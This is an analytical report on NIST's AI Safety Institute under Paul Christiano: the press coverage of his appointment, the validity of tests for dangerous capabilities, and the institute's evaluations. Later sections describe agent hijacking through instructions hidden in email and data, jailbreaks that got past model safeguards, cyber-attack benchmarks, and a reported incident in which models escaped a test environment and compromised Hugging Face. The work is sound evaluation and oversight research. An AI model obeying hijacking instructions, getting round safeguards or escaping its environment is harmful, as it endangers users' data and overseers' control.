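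The December column opened with an unnamed AI policy expert's remark that anyone not looking for the movement's influence was "missing the story". The columnist admitted to having missed it in a recent article on how AI companies protect their models from theft. After reading Politico's reporting on the subject, the columnist searched Google and the Effective Altruism Forum, then listed seven connections. Some involved large sums, including $100 million from Open Philanthropy to a research centre at Georgetown University. Others were slight, such as a book club that two Anthropic employees ran for effective altruists interested in information security.

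Sella Nevo, a RAND researcher whose own ties to the movement were on the list, told the columnist that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably dealt with them. An agency that refused to hire Christiano or anyone else with such ties would have ruled out many of the people who knew how to test frontier models. The columnist still thought people's beliefs mattered, because the public should know who is shaping policy.

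In January 2024 VentureBeat followed up with interviews, mostly with people outside the movement, and credited Politico with prompting the coverage. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, objected to the movement's habit of putting a number on the good people do. Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, said that once people treat the end of the world as a realistic possibility, every other risk seems insignificant. But Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, rejected the idea that officials were "somehow being duped". Marek Posard, a sociologist at RAND, did not find the movement's beliefs particularly helpful, but he said RAND was not set up to let anyone push an ideological agenda.

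The March story was less balanced than the January column. It quoted nobody from the effective altruism movement and nobody at NIST who welcomed the appointment. By then VentureBeat had been covering effective altruists in Washington for about three months. Unhappy NIST staff would naturally have taken their complaint to a reporter who covered the subject, which makes it more plausible that the sources were well placed. But the tip also fitted VentureBeat's existing coverage, and journalists, like everyone else, tend to check such information less strictly. Goldman may well have known more about her sources than she could print, but readers can judge only what she published. Her report makes it plausible that staff were concerned about objectivity, though it doesn't show how many shared that concern.

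### How the story spread

The claim reached a wider audience in April, when Ars Technica included it in an article on Christiano's appointment. Ars Technica described the staff opposition as "rumors", called VentureBeat's story "controversial" and mentioned that its sources were anonymous. But it changed the reason given for the revolt, writing that staff were rebelling "seemingly because of Christiano's so-called 'AI doomer' views". VentureBeat had written about his ties to effective altruism and longtermism, and had not used the word "doomer" or mentioned his estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe. Objecting to those estimates means disagreeing about evidence, whereas objecting to his associations means doubting his impartiality, a doubt that would apply equally to an effective altruist who thought AI was harmless.

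Ars Technica also quoted two critics by name, neither of whom worked at NIST. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, placed most of the blame on Biden's executive order, which she said had directed NIST to "worry about these fantasy scenarios". She thought the agency could have taken a different direction. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, accused Christiano on X of inventing his probabilities. Both spoke for themselves, so their criticism does not corroborate the account of a staff revolt.

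The discussion site Slashdot then republished much of the Ars Technica article. Its extract included the threats to resign but left out Ars Technica's statement that it had looked for signs that anyone planned to leave and found none.

Other websites altered the story further. Fudzilla, a technology news site, stated as fact that "NIST's staff aren't happy with the choice", then cited VentureBeat's two sources. TFTC's *‘AI Doomer’ Paul Christiano Appointed to Lead US AI Safety Efforts* (2024) softened the threats, describing some employees as "considering resignation". Global Village Space's *NIST Employees Express Opposition to Potential Appointment of ‘Effective Altruist’ AI Researcher* said staff had threatened to resign because the hiring process was rushed and lacked transparency. VentureBeat had reported that staff objected to the appointment itself, and had attributed the complaint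 about haste to a single source.

These outlets offered no new sources for the revolt. Their April coverage still relied on the anonymous sources VentureBeat had spoken to in March. Between them they gave three different reasons for the revolt (Christiano's associations, his predictions and the way Commerce had hired him), but the differences came from rewriting.

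## Can a measurement agency assess harms that have not yet happened?

The coverage mixed up two complaints. One was that Christiano's beliefs might bias the institute's work. The other was that a test for a "dangerous capability" may not be measurement in NIST's sense, whoever runs it. Ars Technica's article on the appointment, which NewsBlur reproduces, raised the fear that hiring an "AI doomer" would encourage "non-scientific thinking". Within a few lines it moved to the second complaint, contrasting NIST's mission with effective altruism and longtermism, which it described as "more subjective and opinion-based". But a person's philosophy doesn't determine whether the tests they run are sound.

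Divyansh Kaushik, the policy specialist who commented on the reported revolt, thought Christiano "extremely qualified" but was uneasy about the programme. He told VentureBeat that NIST had always done "methodical measurement research that is highly grounded" and was now in "uncharted territory" because it had to evaluate "hypothetical risks from general purpose models". He wanted the institute to build on NIST's strengths and not try to remake its mission. If the method was the problem, replacing Christiano with someone with no ties to effective altruism would not have solved it.

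### What a test score leaves out

The radiation dose from a mammography machine can be measured in a standard unit, compared with a reference, and reported with a stated uncertainty, but the ability to help someone make a biological weapon has no unit or reference. Researchers call such an ability a construct, an abstract quality that nobody can measure directly. Evaluators have to pick a substitute task, called a proxy, and argue that performance on it reveals the ability.

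Suppose a model correctly answers 80 out of 100 questions about laboratory work. Before evaluators can conclude that it is dangerous, they have to show that it would do about as well on other questions of the same kind, that it can guide a beginner through real laboratory work, and that its help would extend to work with a dangerous agent. They also need some reason to think that an attacker with this help could get the materials and carry out an attack. If any of these steps fails, the score is only weak evidence of harm.

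Statisticians know how to handle the step from these questions to similar ones. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of questions that the test represents. The simplest estimate of the uncertainty in the wider figure is the standard deviation of the question scores, s, divided by the square root of the number of questions, n. For 80 correct answers out of 100, s is 0.4:

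standard error = s / √n = 0.4 / √100 = 0.04

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the model's accuracy on similar questions is probably between 72% and 88%. NIST used results from 22 language models on three benchmarks to show that a more complex statistical model can often narrow such intervals if its extra assumptions hold.

None of this shows whether questions about laboratory work are a good proxy for making a weapon. Better statistics would give a more precise estimate of how well the model answers the questions, but would not strengthen the rest of the argument. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a paper on the validity of AI evaluations, holds that the wider the gap between a measurement and the claim based on it, the stronger the justification has to be. The gap between a quiz and a biological attack is very wide, so the claim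 would need strong justification.

NIST's own staff have conceded much of this. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman wrote for the institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone whether the measurements are valid. Their open questions include how well pre-release tests predict a model's effects after release. In January 2026, more than two years after Biden's order, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

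The institute had made similar admissions a year earlier in NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for AI developers. The guide warned that cheap early tests may suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm. An attack usually involves a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. Controls on physical materials may matter far more than the model's abilities. Realistic tests can also be too dangerous or unethical to run, such as making a volatile chemical weapon to check whether a chatbot's instructions work.

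SIIA, a trade association for the software industry, had asked the institute to label practices as "aspirational" where technical guidance did not yet exist. Its members stood to benefit from less demanding guidance, but they and NIST's scientists largely agreed on the limits of measurement.

Evaluators of AI models have very few real attacks to compare their scores with, and everyone hopes there will never be any that cause the worst harms. This lack of evidence describes the difficulty more precisely than Kaushik's word "hypothetical" does. Weather forecasts are also about events that have not happened, but forecasters can compare years of old forecasts with the weather that followed.

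### What a test can establish

A capability can exist now even if the harm lies in the future. A model that finds a flaw in real software and writes a program to exploit it has that ability on the day of the test. Evaluators can repeat the test and compare the result with that of an older model or a human expert. How much they can conclude about misuse depends on how well the test stands in for it. In an appendix to the 2025 draft, NIST sorted tests by how closely they resemble the misuse that worries evaluators.

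| Relation to the misuse | Example | What a result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same task | An authorised attempt to break into a real computer system | A direct judgement of how useful the model would be to an attacker |
| The same skills with a safer target | Helping a person make a harmless biological agent that resembles a dangerous one | Almost as much, if the safer version really needs the same skills |
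| One step of the misuse | Helping novices with an especially hard part of a biological procedure | A poor result is strong evidence that the model would fail at the whole task |
| A task that needs similar skills | Studying how models help in ordinary biology laboratories | It depends on the similarity; a distant task gives only a rough limit on the model's ability |
| An easier task | Finding security flaws in short pieces of code | A poor result suggests that the model is not a significant risk |

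A model's failure on a less realistic test is more informative than its success. A model that cannot find a flaw in a short piece of code is unlikely to be able to break into a well-defended network, but it may still be unable to break in even if it finds the flaw. The institute could therefore support some claims that a model was safe in a particular respect long before anyone had worked out how test scores relate to real harm, but it needed much more realistic tests to support claims that a model was dangerous.

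Even the reassuring claims rest on two assumptions. The first is that evaluators tried hard enough to get the model's best performance, which is why NIST advises them to adjust the prompts, add software tools or train the model further. The second is that experts are right that the proxy is easier than the real task for an AI model, even though different things may be difficult for a model and a human. NIST's 2026 statistical work gives some reason to doubt that experts always judge this correctly. One of its three benchmarks was GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard biology, physics and chemistry questions labelled for difficulty by their writers. The labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models. NIST suggested that different questions may be hard for models and people, or that the labels may have been inaccurate even for people. Either explanation would weaken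 a safety claim that depends on an expert's sense of what is easy.

The objection to the method is therefore stronger for some dangers than for others. In cybersecurity, evaluators can test a model on real software, so the test can be almost identical to the misuse. In biology, they have to stop well short of making a weapon and infer the rest. Field studies and incident records could eventually show whether those inferences were right, but most of that evidence was still missing two years after Christiano's appointment. When NIST (2026) reviewed how organisations monitor AI systems after release, it found repeated calls for guidance on both types of evidence.

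Christiano's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, at least, does not affect a model's test score. If a model completes 37 of 100 tasks, the result is 37 whether the evaluator thinks the chance of an AI takeover is 1% or 50%. Christiano has never claimed that his figures were measurements, and in his 2026 lectures, which he published with Wiblin, he called any such number "an expression of someone's subjective opinion". Timnit Gebru's charge that he made the figures up applies to his blog post, not to his competence as a tester.

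### Bender's objection and the harms of today

Emily Bender blamed Biden's executive order for directing NIST towards "fantasy scenarios". She also told Ars Technica that the agency gained nothing by including them in its research on how organisations use automation. She said the AI safety narrative "takes people out of the picture", when the real worry should be what people do with technology.

Biden signed the order more than five months before Raimondo announced Christiano's appointment, so this work was required whoever got the job. That common reply defends Christiano, but it does not answer Bender, because a president can order an agency to do something pointless. Her objection depends on whether the scenarios really were fantasies.

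Most of these harms were not the kind Bender described. The order's examples of weapons and cyber attacks involve people misusing a model, and the institute's 2025 draft covered only deliberate misuse, not accidents. So the institute was studying what people do with technology, as Bender wanted. Her description fits much better with the order's other example, a model that evades human control through deception. In April 2024 there was little evidence that any model could do this on a dangerous scale, and the Alignment Research Center's test of GPT-4 the year before had suggested that that model could not.

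By 2026 there was more evidence. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models had escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An escape from human control is hard to dismiss as fantasy once something like it has happened. The incident does not show that AI is likely to wipe out humanity, though, because people were still involved, having built the models and run the test. Bender was still criticising talk of existential risk that May. The podcast *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) criticises a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted on the subject. It came out before the Hugging Face incident, so it does not show what she thought of the incident.

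VentureBeat had also repeated the complaint that effective altruists neglect present harms, such as bias and misinformation. Biden's order did address present harms. Its guiding principles, as printed in the Federal Register, include civil rights, consumer protection and privacy, and its definition of red-teaming covers the search for "discriminatory outputs". The institute's 2025 draft also dealt with some present harms, as it applied to models that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

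The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, noted that the misuse guidance did not help developers prevent bias in their models or unlawful discrimination. NIST had warned that the draft did not cover every important risk and referred readers to its other publications, including the AI Risk Management Framework. This division of labour was reasonable in principle, but it meant that the new unit, which had access to the most advanced models, worked mainly on other risks.

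Civil rights groups were still making the complaint in 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations responded to CAISI's draft advice on testing language models in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The alliance had tried out the advice by testing whether several models showed racial bias when they recommended houses to potential buyers. It looked in particular for steering, which means guiding buyers towards or away from certain areas because of their race. It concluded that the most important decisions came at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure and why. It also said that existing benchmarks had left steering and several related harms largely unmeasured.

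The letter also shows that present harms can be hard to measure. The alliance scored the models' answers automatically, and its staff found failures that the scoring had missed only when they checked the raw data by hand. It warned that a model may do well on a fairness benchmark because the benchmark leaves out the kinds of discrimination the model produces. The same problem of validity affects tests for weapons. But evaluators of bias have two advantages: they can change a buyer's race, keep everything else the same and see whether the recommendation changes, and they can compare their results with real cases of discrimination.

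The critics were right that the institute prioritised security, but they did not show that NIST had taken money or staff away from work on bias, or that Christiano had set the priority. The priority was Biden's, and it continued after he left office. Donald Trump's administration rescinded Biden's order, but the government continued to evaluate AI models, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes an apparent shift from AI safety towards security, with an emphasis on cyber attacks and critical infrastructure. Support for the tests did not depend on sharing Christiano's philosophy. Jay Obernolte, one of the members of Congress who had criticised AI safety research in the December 2023 letter, later announced a bill to make CAISI's evaluation work permanent, as MeriTalk reported.

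A government choosing whether to spend its next million dollars on countering biological weapons or housing discrimination has to decide which harm matters more. Measurement science cannot settle that question, and the answer will depend partly on the beliefs of whoever decides.

### How beliefs could affect the tests

The fear about Christiano's objectivity is most plausible in the choice of what to test. In its 2025 draft, NIST advised developers to estimate how likely and how damaging each kind of misuse would be, then test for the capabilities these assessments identified. Judgements about probability therefore help determine which tests are run, even though no probability goes into the scores. A head of AI safety who thought an AI takeover was the main danger might spend too much of a small budget testing whether models can copy themselves, and too little on tests related to fraud.

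Evaluators' beliefs can also affect how hard they try to draw out a model's capabilities. More time, better prompts and extra tools usually raise the score. Before he joined the government, Christiano wrote that "underestimating model capabilities and walking into danger" was a much larger risk than causing an accident during an evaluation. That is a sensible attitude for a safety tester, and NIST's advice to seek a model's best performance follows the same reasoning. Still, a tester who thinks this way may keep working on a model that seems harmless and accept an alarming result too quickly. If testers put much more effort into one company's model than another's, the comparison would be misleading.

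Someone then has to decide what score counts as dangerous. A model's ability to find software flaws increases gradually, with no natural line between safe and unsafe. Christiano had publicly supported using such thresholds. In October 2023 he argued that good "responsible scaling policies", under which companies promise stronger protections as their models become more capable, could greatly reduce the risk, partly by making a pause in development more likely if the protections were not ready in time. Under such a policy, the threshold determines when a company has to act, so an official who favours caution has a reason to set it low.

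The last opportunity for bias is in the write-up, where two people can describe the same data differently. If a model helps novices with one difficult laboratory step, one person may report that it "could assist in making biological weapons" while the other reports that it passed one test out of many.

People who think catastrophic risks are a fantasy can make the same mistakes in the other direction. They might skip a test, run it without giving the model tools, or set the threshold so high that no current system could reach it. A rule against hiring effective altruists would have removed one set of beliefs from the institute and left the others in place. It makes more sense to ask what stops any leader's beliefs from deciding the result.

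Publishing evaluation methods is one safeguard. NIST asked developers to describe each evaluation in enough detail for others to reproduce it, including how the task relates to the misuse being assessed and where the uncertainties lie. If the institute does the same, a laboratory whose staff think Christiano is far too pessimistic can repeat the test. Repeating it would expose a careless score, an unfair comparison or an exaggerated conclusion, but would not reveal that the institute had tested for the wrong danger.

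Outside comment can improve such assessments. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first version of the misuse guidance, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The revised version put more emphasis on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. This guards against a common exaggeration, since a chatbot that repeats a chemistry textbook adds little danger if the textbook is in every library. The AI Alliance, a coalition of technology organisations, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations, and the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) also noted changes in line with the group's earlier advice. Both groups had an interest in claiming influence, but NIST's own list of revisions suggests that the consultation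 changed the text.

Shared methods across governments provide a further check, because an evaluator who departs from them has to explain why. The institute founded an international network of government testing bodies in November 2024, and in February 2026 the network's ten members published a list of shared practices and open questions (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026). The check is weaker if the members all started from the same assumptions about which dangers deserve attention, which is quite possible in a network that one of them founded.

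Secrecy limits all these safeguards. A detailed test for help with biological weapons could itself be useful to someone trying to make one, so NIST allows developers to share sensitive details only with national security authorities. Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, went further by creating a classified process for assessing models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold, after consulting other officials. The head of AI safety at NIST therefore doesn't make that decision, but outside scientists still cannot check a classified test.

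The objection to Christiano's beliefs justifies independent review of what the institute tests, how hard it tests and what thresholds it sets. It does not justify keeping him out, because any qualified replacement would also have had beliefs about these questions, and none of the critics quoted in the coverage pointed to a test he had distorted. The objection to the method is more serious. The tests are still useful, but the objection limits what NIST can claim from them. The institute can report how well a model performed a defined task and how uncertain that result is. Until there is evidence connecting the task to real attacks, it should present any statement about the resulting danger as expert judgement, particularly in biology, where the tests are furthest from the harm.

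## What did the institute do while he led its safety work?

When VentureBeat reported NIST staff members' fears in March 2024, the institute had not published a test of any model, so nobody could check those fears against its work. By the summer of 2026 it had published guidance for developers, two joint evaluations with its British counterpart, a security study and several reports on Chinese models. This record is incomplete because the institute chose what to release, but it covers most of the critics' concerns.

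### Access to unreleased models

Biden's order required developers to report their own test results. To run its own tests before a release, the institute needed the companies' cooperation. On 29 August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with the British institute. The announcement does not mention any power to delay a release.

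TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* quotes Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, as saying that the British institute had already tested an earlier Claude model before its release that year.

The agreements outlasted the administration that signed them. OpenAI later said that its work with the two governments had produced "real-world security improvements", including stronger safeguards against biological misuse. CyberScoop reported that NIST's work on the company's AI agents had yielded insights into two new vulnerabilities. OpenAI has an interest in showing that voluntary testing works, since the alternative is compulsory testing, but finding and fixing a vulnerability is a more concrete result than most such partnerships produce.

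### The guidance on misuse

A month before the agreements, the institute had released the first public draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). The draft recommends that developers predict how people might misuse a model, protect it from theft, test it, decide before release whether the safeguards are good enough, and watch for misuse afterwards.

The guide was the institute's best opportunity to include speculative dangers in government advice, but it left them out. It does not cover AI systems that pursue their own goals, the danger Christiano had written about most. Revisions after the public comments put more emphasis on marginal risk, which made the guide even less speculative.

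### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The institute used its new access within two months, when it and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The two institutes then tested OpenAI's o1, which came out on 5 December. They gave each developer their findings before the release and published them afterwards, in November and December. The reports do not establish whether either company changed its model as a result.

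In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The evaluators' software sent it a task description and a list of tools, turned its reply into a command, ran the command on an isolated virtual computer, and added the result to the next prompt. These steps repeated until the agent finished or reached the step limit. Before the tests, staff tried the system on separate practice tasks and fixed problems that might have limited the model's performance.

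The institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with its previous version and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. They compared o1 with those same three models and the upgraded Sonnet. The table gives the main scores from their summaries, each next to the best comparison model's score.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
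| Hacking tasks at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine learning model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The British hacking suite had 47 tasks, but only 13 were at apprentice level, so each of those accounted for about eight percentage points of the apprentice-level score. On the machine learning test, 0% meant no improvement on the starting model and 100% meant the best result any human had achieved. For o1, this score was an average over only nine tasks.

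The American institute tested the models on biology with LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work. The o1 test had 1,166 questions in five categories, including 600 on DNA and protein sequences, 108 on laboratory protocols and 33 on cloning genes. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reported that Sonnet alone did significantly worse than human experts in most categories. With software for analysing sequences, which the humans could also use, it beat the experts on the sequence questions. On those questions, o1 came close to the experts.

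The institute also checked whether the multiple-choice format inflated the scores. It rewrote 200 of the sequence questions without answer options, and o1 and most of the other models did worse. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379. Evaluators seeking an alarming result would have had little reason to run this check.

Only the Sonnet evaluation covered safeguards. The American team tried publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and got past the safeguards in most cases. The British team had similar success with public and private jailbreaks. Both teams said these results were consistent with earlier research on other models.

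The institutes told readers not to treat the results as a sign that either model was safe or suitable for release. They had tested briefly and spent much less on each task than hiring a person would have cost, so the models might have been capable of more. In the first test, they had tuned their agents mainly for the Sonnet models, which could have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. In the second, o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its output, which the evaluators had to work around.

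The upgraded Sonnet's scores also differed between the two reports, which is another reason for caution. It scored 36% on the British apprentice-level tasks in November and 46% in December. On the American machine learning test, it scored 57% in November and at most 49% in December. The November scores came from a pre-release version, and the evaluators may have changed their agents or scoring between the reports. Still, Sonnet's scores changed by about as much as different models' scores differ in the table.

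### How much o1's hacking score proves

o1's clearest lead was on Cybench, the American institute's set of 40 hacking challenges. Researchers at Stanford had collected them from competitions in which teams break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Each model made ten attempts at every challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and the headline score counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. By this measure, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that o1 solved 18 challenges (45%), while the upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview each solved 14 (35%).

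The report gives standard errors of 8.0 percentage points for o1 and 7.6 for Sonnet. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference between them would be:

√(8.0² + 7.6²) ≈ 11.0 percentage points

The 10-point gap is smaller than that. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 12 points in Sonnet's favour to 32 points in o1's, so this calculation does not show which model was better.

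It is too pessimistic, however, because the two models attempted the same challenges. Much of the uncertainty in each score comes from the choice of challenges, and a hard set lowers both scores together. A paired comparison removes this shared uncertainty by looking at each challenge separately. o1 solved everything that any other model solved, so there were four challenges that only o1 solved out of the pair, and none that only Sonnet solved. If each of those four counts as 1 and the other 36 count as 0, the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. Dividing by √39, because the report uses one less than the number of tasks, gives:

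0.3 / √39 ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points

The gap is now about twice its standard error, which is usually just enough to be statistically significant. But this method is unreliable when the models disagree on only four challenges. A simpler check treats each disagreement as a coin toss. If the models were equally good, all four would favour the same one about one time in eight, so the result is suggestive but not strong evidence that o1 was better.

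The results on individual challenges are more informative. The o1 model solved three cryptography challenges that no other model solved. It solved one in all ten attempts, which is hard to attribute to luck, another in three attempts, and the last in only one. If its true chance of solving that last challenge was one in ten per attempt, it would fail all ten attempts in a new set about 35% of the time, and its headline score would then fall to 42.5%.

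The data therefore support the claim that o1 could solve at least one cryptography problem that the other models could not, and was probably somewhat better at such problems, but not the claim that it was ten points better at hacking. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* similarly found o1 largely on par with the other models except in cryptography. It also warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error, although it reported the 45% and 35% figures without their standard errors.

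These scores are now out of date. In 2024 no model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. A year later the institute, by then called CAISI, reported a Cybench score of 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 in a report on the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Differences in scoring and set-up make the comparison with o1 inexact, but the improvement is far larger than the gaps between the 2024 scores. By July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) listed Cybench among its "historical benchmarks". Its replacement had 285 difficult challenges, of which GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The larger set made this measurement about three times as precise as o1's.

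### Hijacked agents

On 17 January 2025, three days before Biden left office, the institute (later renamed CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a study of a danger to ordinary users of AI. An agent reading someone's email may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a message, as if they came from its user. The study calls this agent hijacking.

The institute started with AgentDojo, a public test developed at the Swiss university ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent tries to carry out a legitimate request but encounters data containing an attack. The institute's staff fixed bugs in the test and added attacks that made the agent run an unknown program, send out the user's files or write personalised phishing emails.

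The institute's staff tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's existing attacks. The strongest of those attacks worked 11% of the time. The staff and British colleagues then developed new attacks specifically for Sonnet, using some of the workspace tasks and keeping others for the final test. On those unseen tasks, the best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

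The institute then looked at five malicious tasks in more detail. On average, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time, and 25 attempts raised this to 80%. If every task had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, all 25 attempts would almost never have failed. Success rates differed widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show, so the institute recommended reporting each task separately. The tasks also ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, so an average mixed trivial harms with serious ones.

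The study tested one model in simulated settings, so it does not show how often criminals hijack agents in practice. The institute released its improved code, so other researchers could repeat the work. It also kept working on the problem, and in 2026 CAISI still described hijacking as a key area of focus.

### DeepSeek and Kimi K3

Under Trump, the institute's best-known evaluations were of Chinese models. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The institute used 19 public and private benchmarks.

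In his AI Action Plan, Trump had told the institute to evaluate Chinese models. In the institute's evaluation of DeepSeek's models, the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more of the tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those on American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

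NIST's announcement was less cautious in tone than the 2024 reports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in it that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford accepted that the models were easier to jailbreak and sometimes echoed the Chinese government. But he accused NIST of confusing DeepSeek's own online service with copies of the model that people download and run themselves, and he complained that NIST gave no method for its claim about cost. The distinction matters for privacy, since someone who runs a model on their own computer need not send DeepSeek any data. It does not refute the finding on hijacking, because an agent that obeys an attacker is dangerous on any computer.

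The institute later published a cost comparison that did not suit Lutnick's message. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) found the Chinese model cheaper than the most comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. It said it had committed to the benchmarks in advance, which stops an evaluator from keeping only the tests that favour one side. It estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier.

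The evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was narrower. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out between the two dates, on 23 July. The institutes ran two tests:

- **ExploitBench** has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest downloadable model in cybersecurity. It never reached the most serious outcome, running any code it liked on the target. The most capable models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.
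- **The Last Ones** is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps and about 20 computers. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack once.

One success in ten is a rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The one success does prove that Kimi K3 could complete such an attack, at least against a weak target, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm, and a route that its designers had left open. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business systems if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

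They also disclosed that they had switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so the American scores do not show what an ordinary customer could get those models to do. Even so, the results differ sharply from the British tests of 2024, when o1 failed every task in planning and carrying out attacks at apprentice level or above. By July 2026, two models could finish The Last Ones in six or seven attempts out of ten.

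### How the fears of March 2024 held up

The published work does not show a turn towards speculative risk. None of the main evaluations was designed to measure whether a model could copy itself or take over from humans. The closest was the test of whether o1 and Sonnet could improve other AI models, which related to Christiano's long-standing worry about AI systems that build more capable successors. The institutes gave more practical reasons for the test, for example that a model with little skill at hacking might help someone build a model that was good at it. They reported the results plainly, including that o1 succeeded at only 2% of the British machine learning tasks. The most speculative subject in the programme was biological weapons, and the American institute wrote that it remained uncertain how o1's abilities in that area translated into real-world risk.

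The complaint about present harms has more support. None of the main evaluations tested for bias in hiring, lending or housing, a kind of harm that NIST's earlier risk framework had covered. But they did test for phishing, stolen files and jailbroken chatbots, which were already problems, and the DeepSeek evaluation covered propaganda. The institute mostly chose present harms related to security, in line with both administrations' priorities.

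The 2024 reports were more rigorous than the staff who reportedly feared for the institute's integrity might have expected. They gave standard errors, compared several models, described how the agents worked and listed what the tests could not show. For o1, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the hacking attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were. In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes also tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on three public benchmarks, the kind of comparison between laboratories that NIST has traditionally done. NIST acknowledged that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy for current models, but the aim was to learn how to run a joint test.

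The work also had faults. The samples were small, and the o1 report gives the model's score on apprentice-level hacking tasks as 46% in its list of findings but 36% in its results. Mistakes like these suggest haste rather than ideology, and the pre-release schedule left little time.

The clearest pressure on the institute's neutrality came from its parent department, rather than from the researcher's beliefs that had worried critics in 2024. Lutnick, who wanted to show that America was winning, used the most political language in the record. Politics may also have affected what the institute published. In August 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick to ask why the institute had reportedly stopped releasing results on Chinese censorship (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

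### What Christiano can take credit for

The Commerce Department hired Christiano to design and conduct tests of frontier models, and the institute published such tests within seven months. As head of AI safety, he shares responsibility for the 2024 evaluations, including their caution and small samples, and he very likely influenced them. The joint tests followed the arrangement his earlier project had used for GPT-4, on a larger scale.

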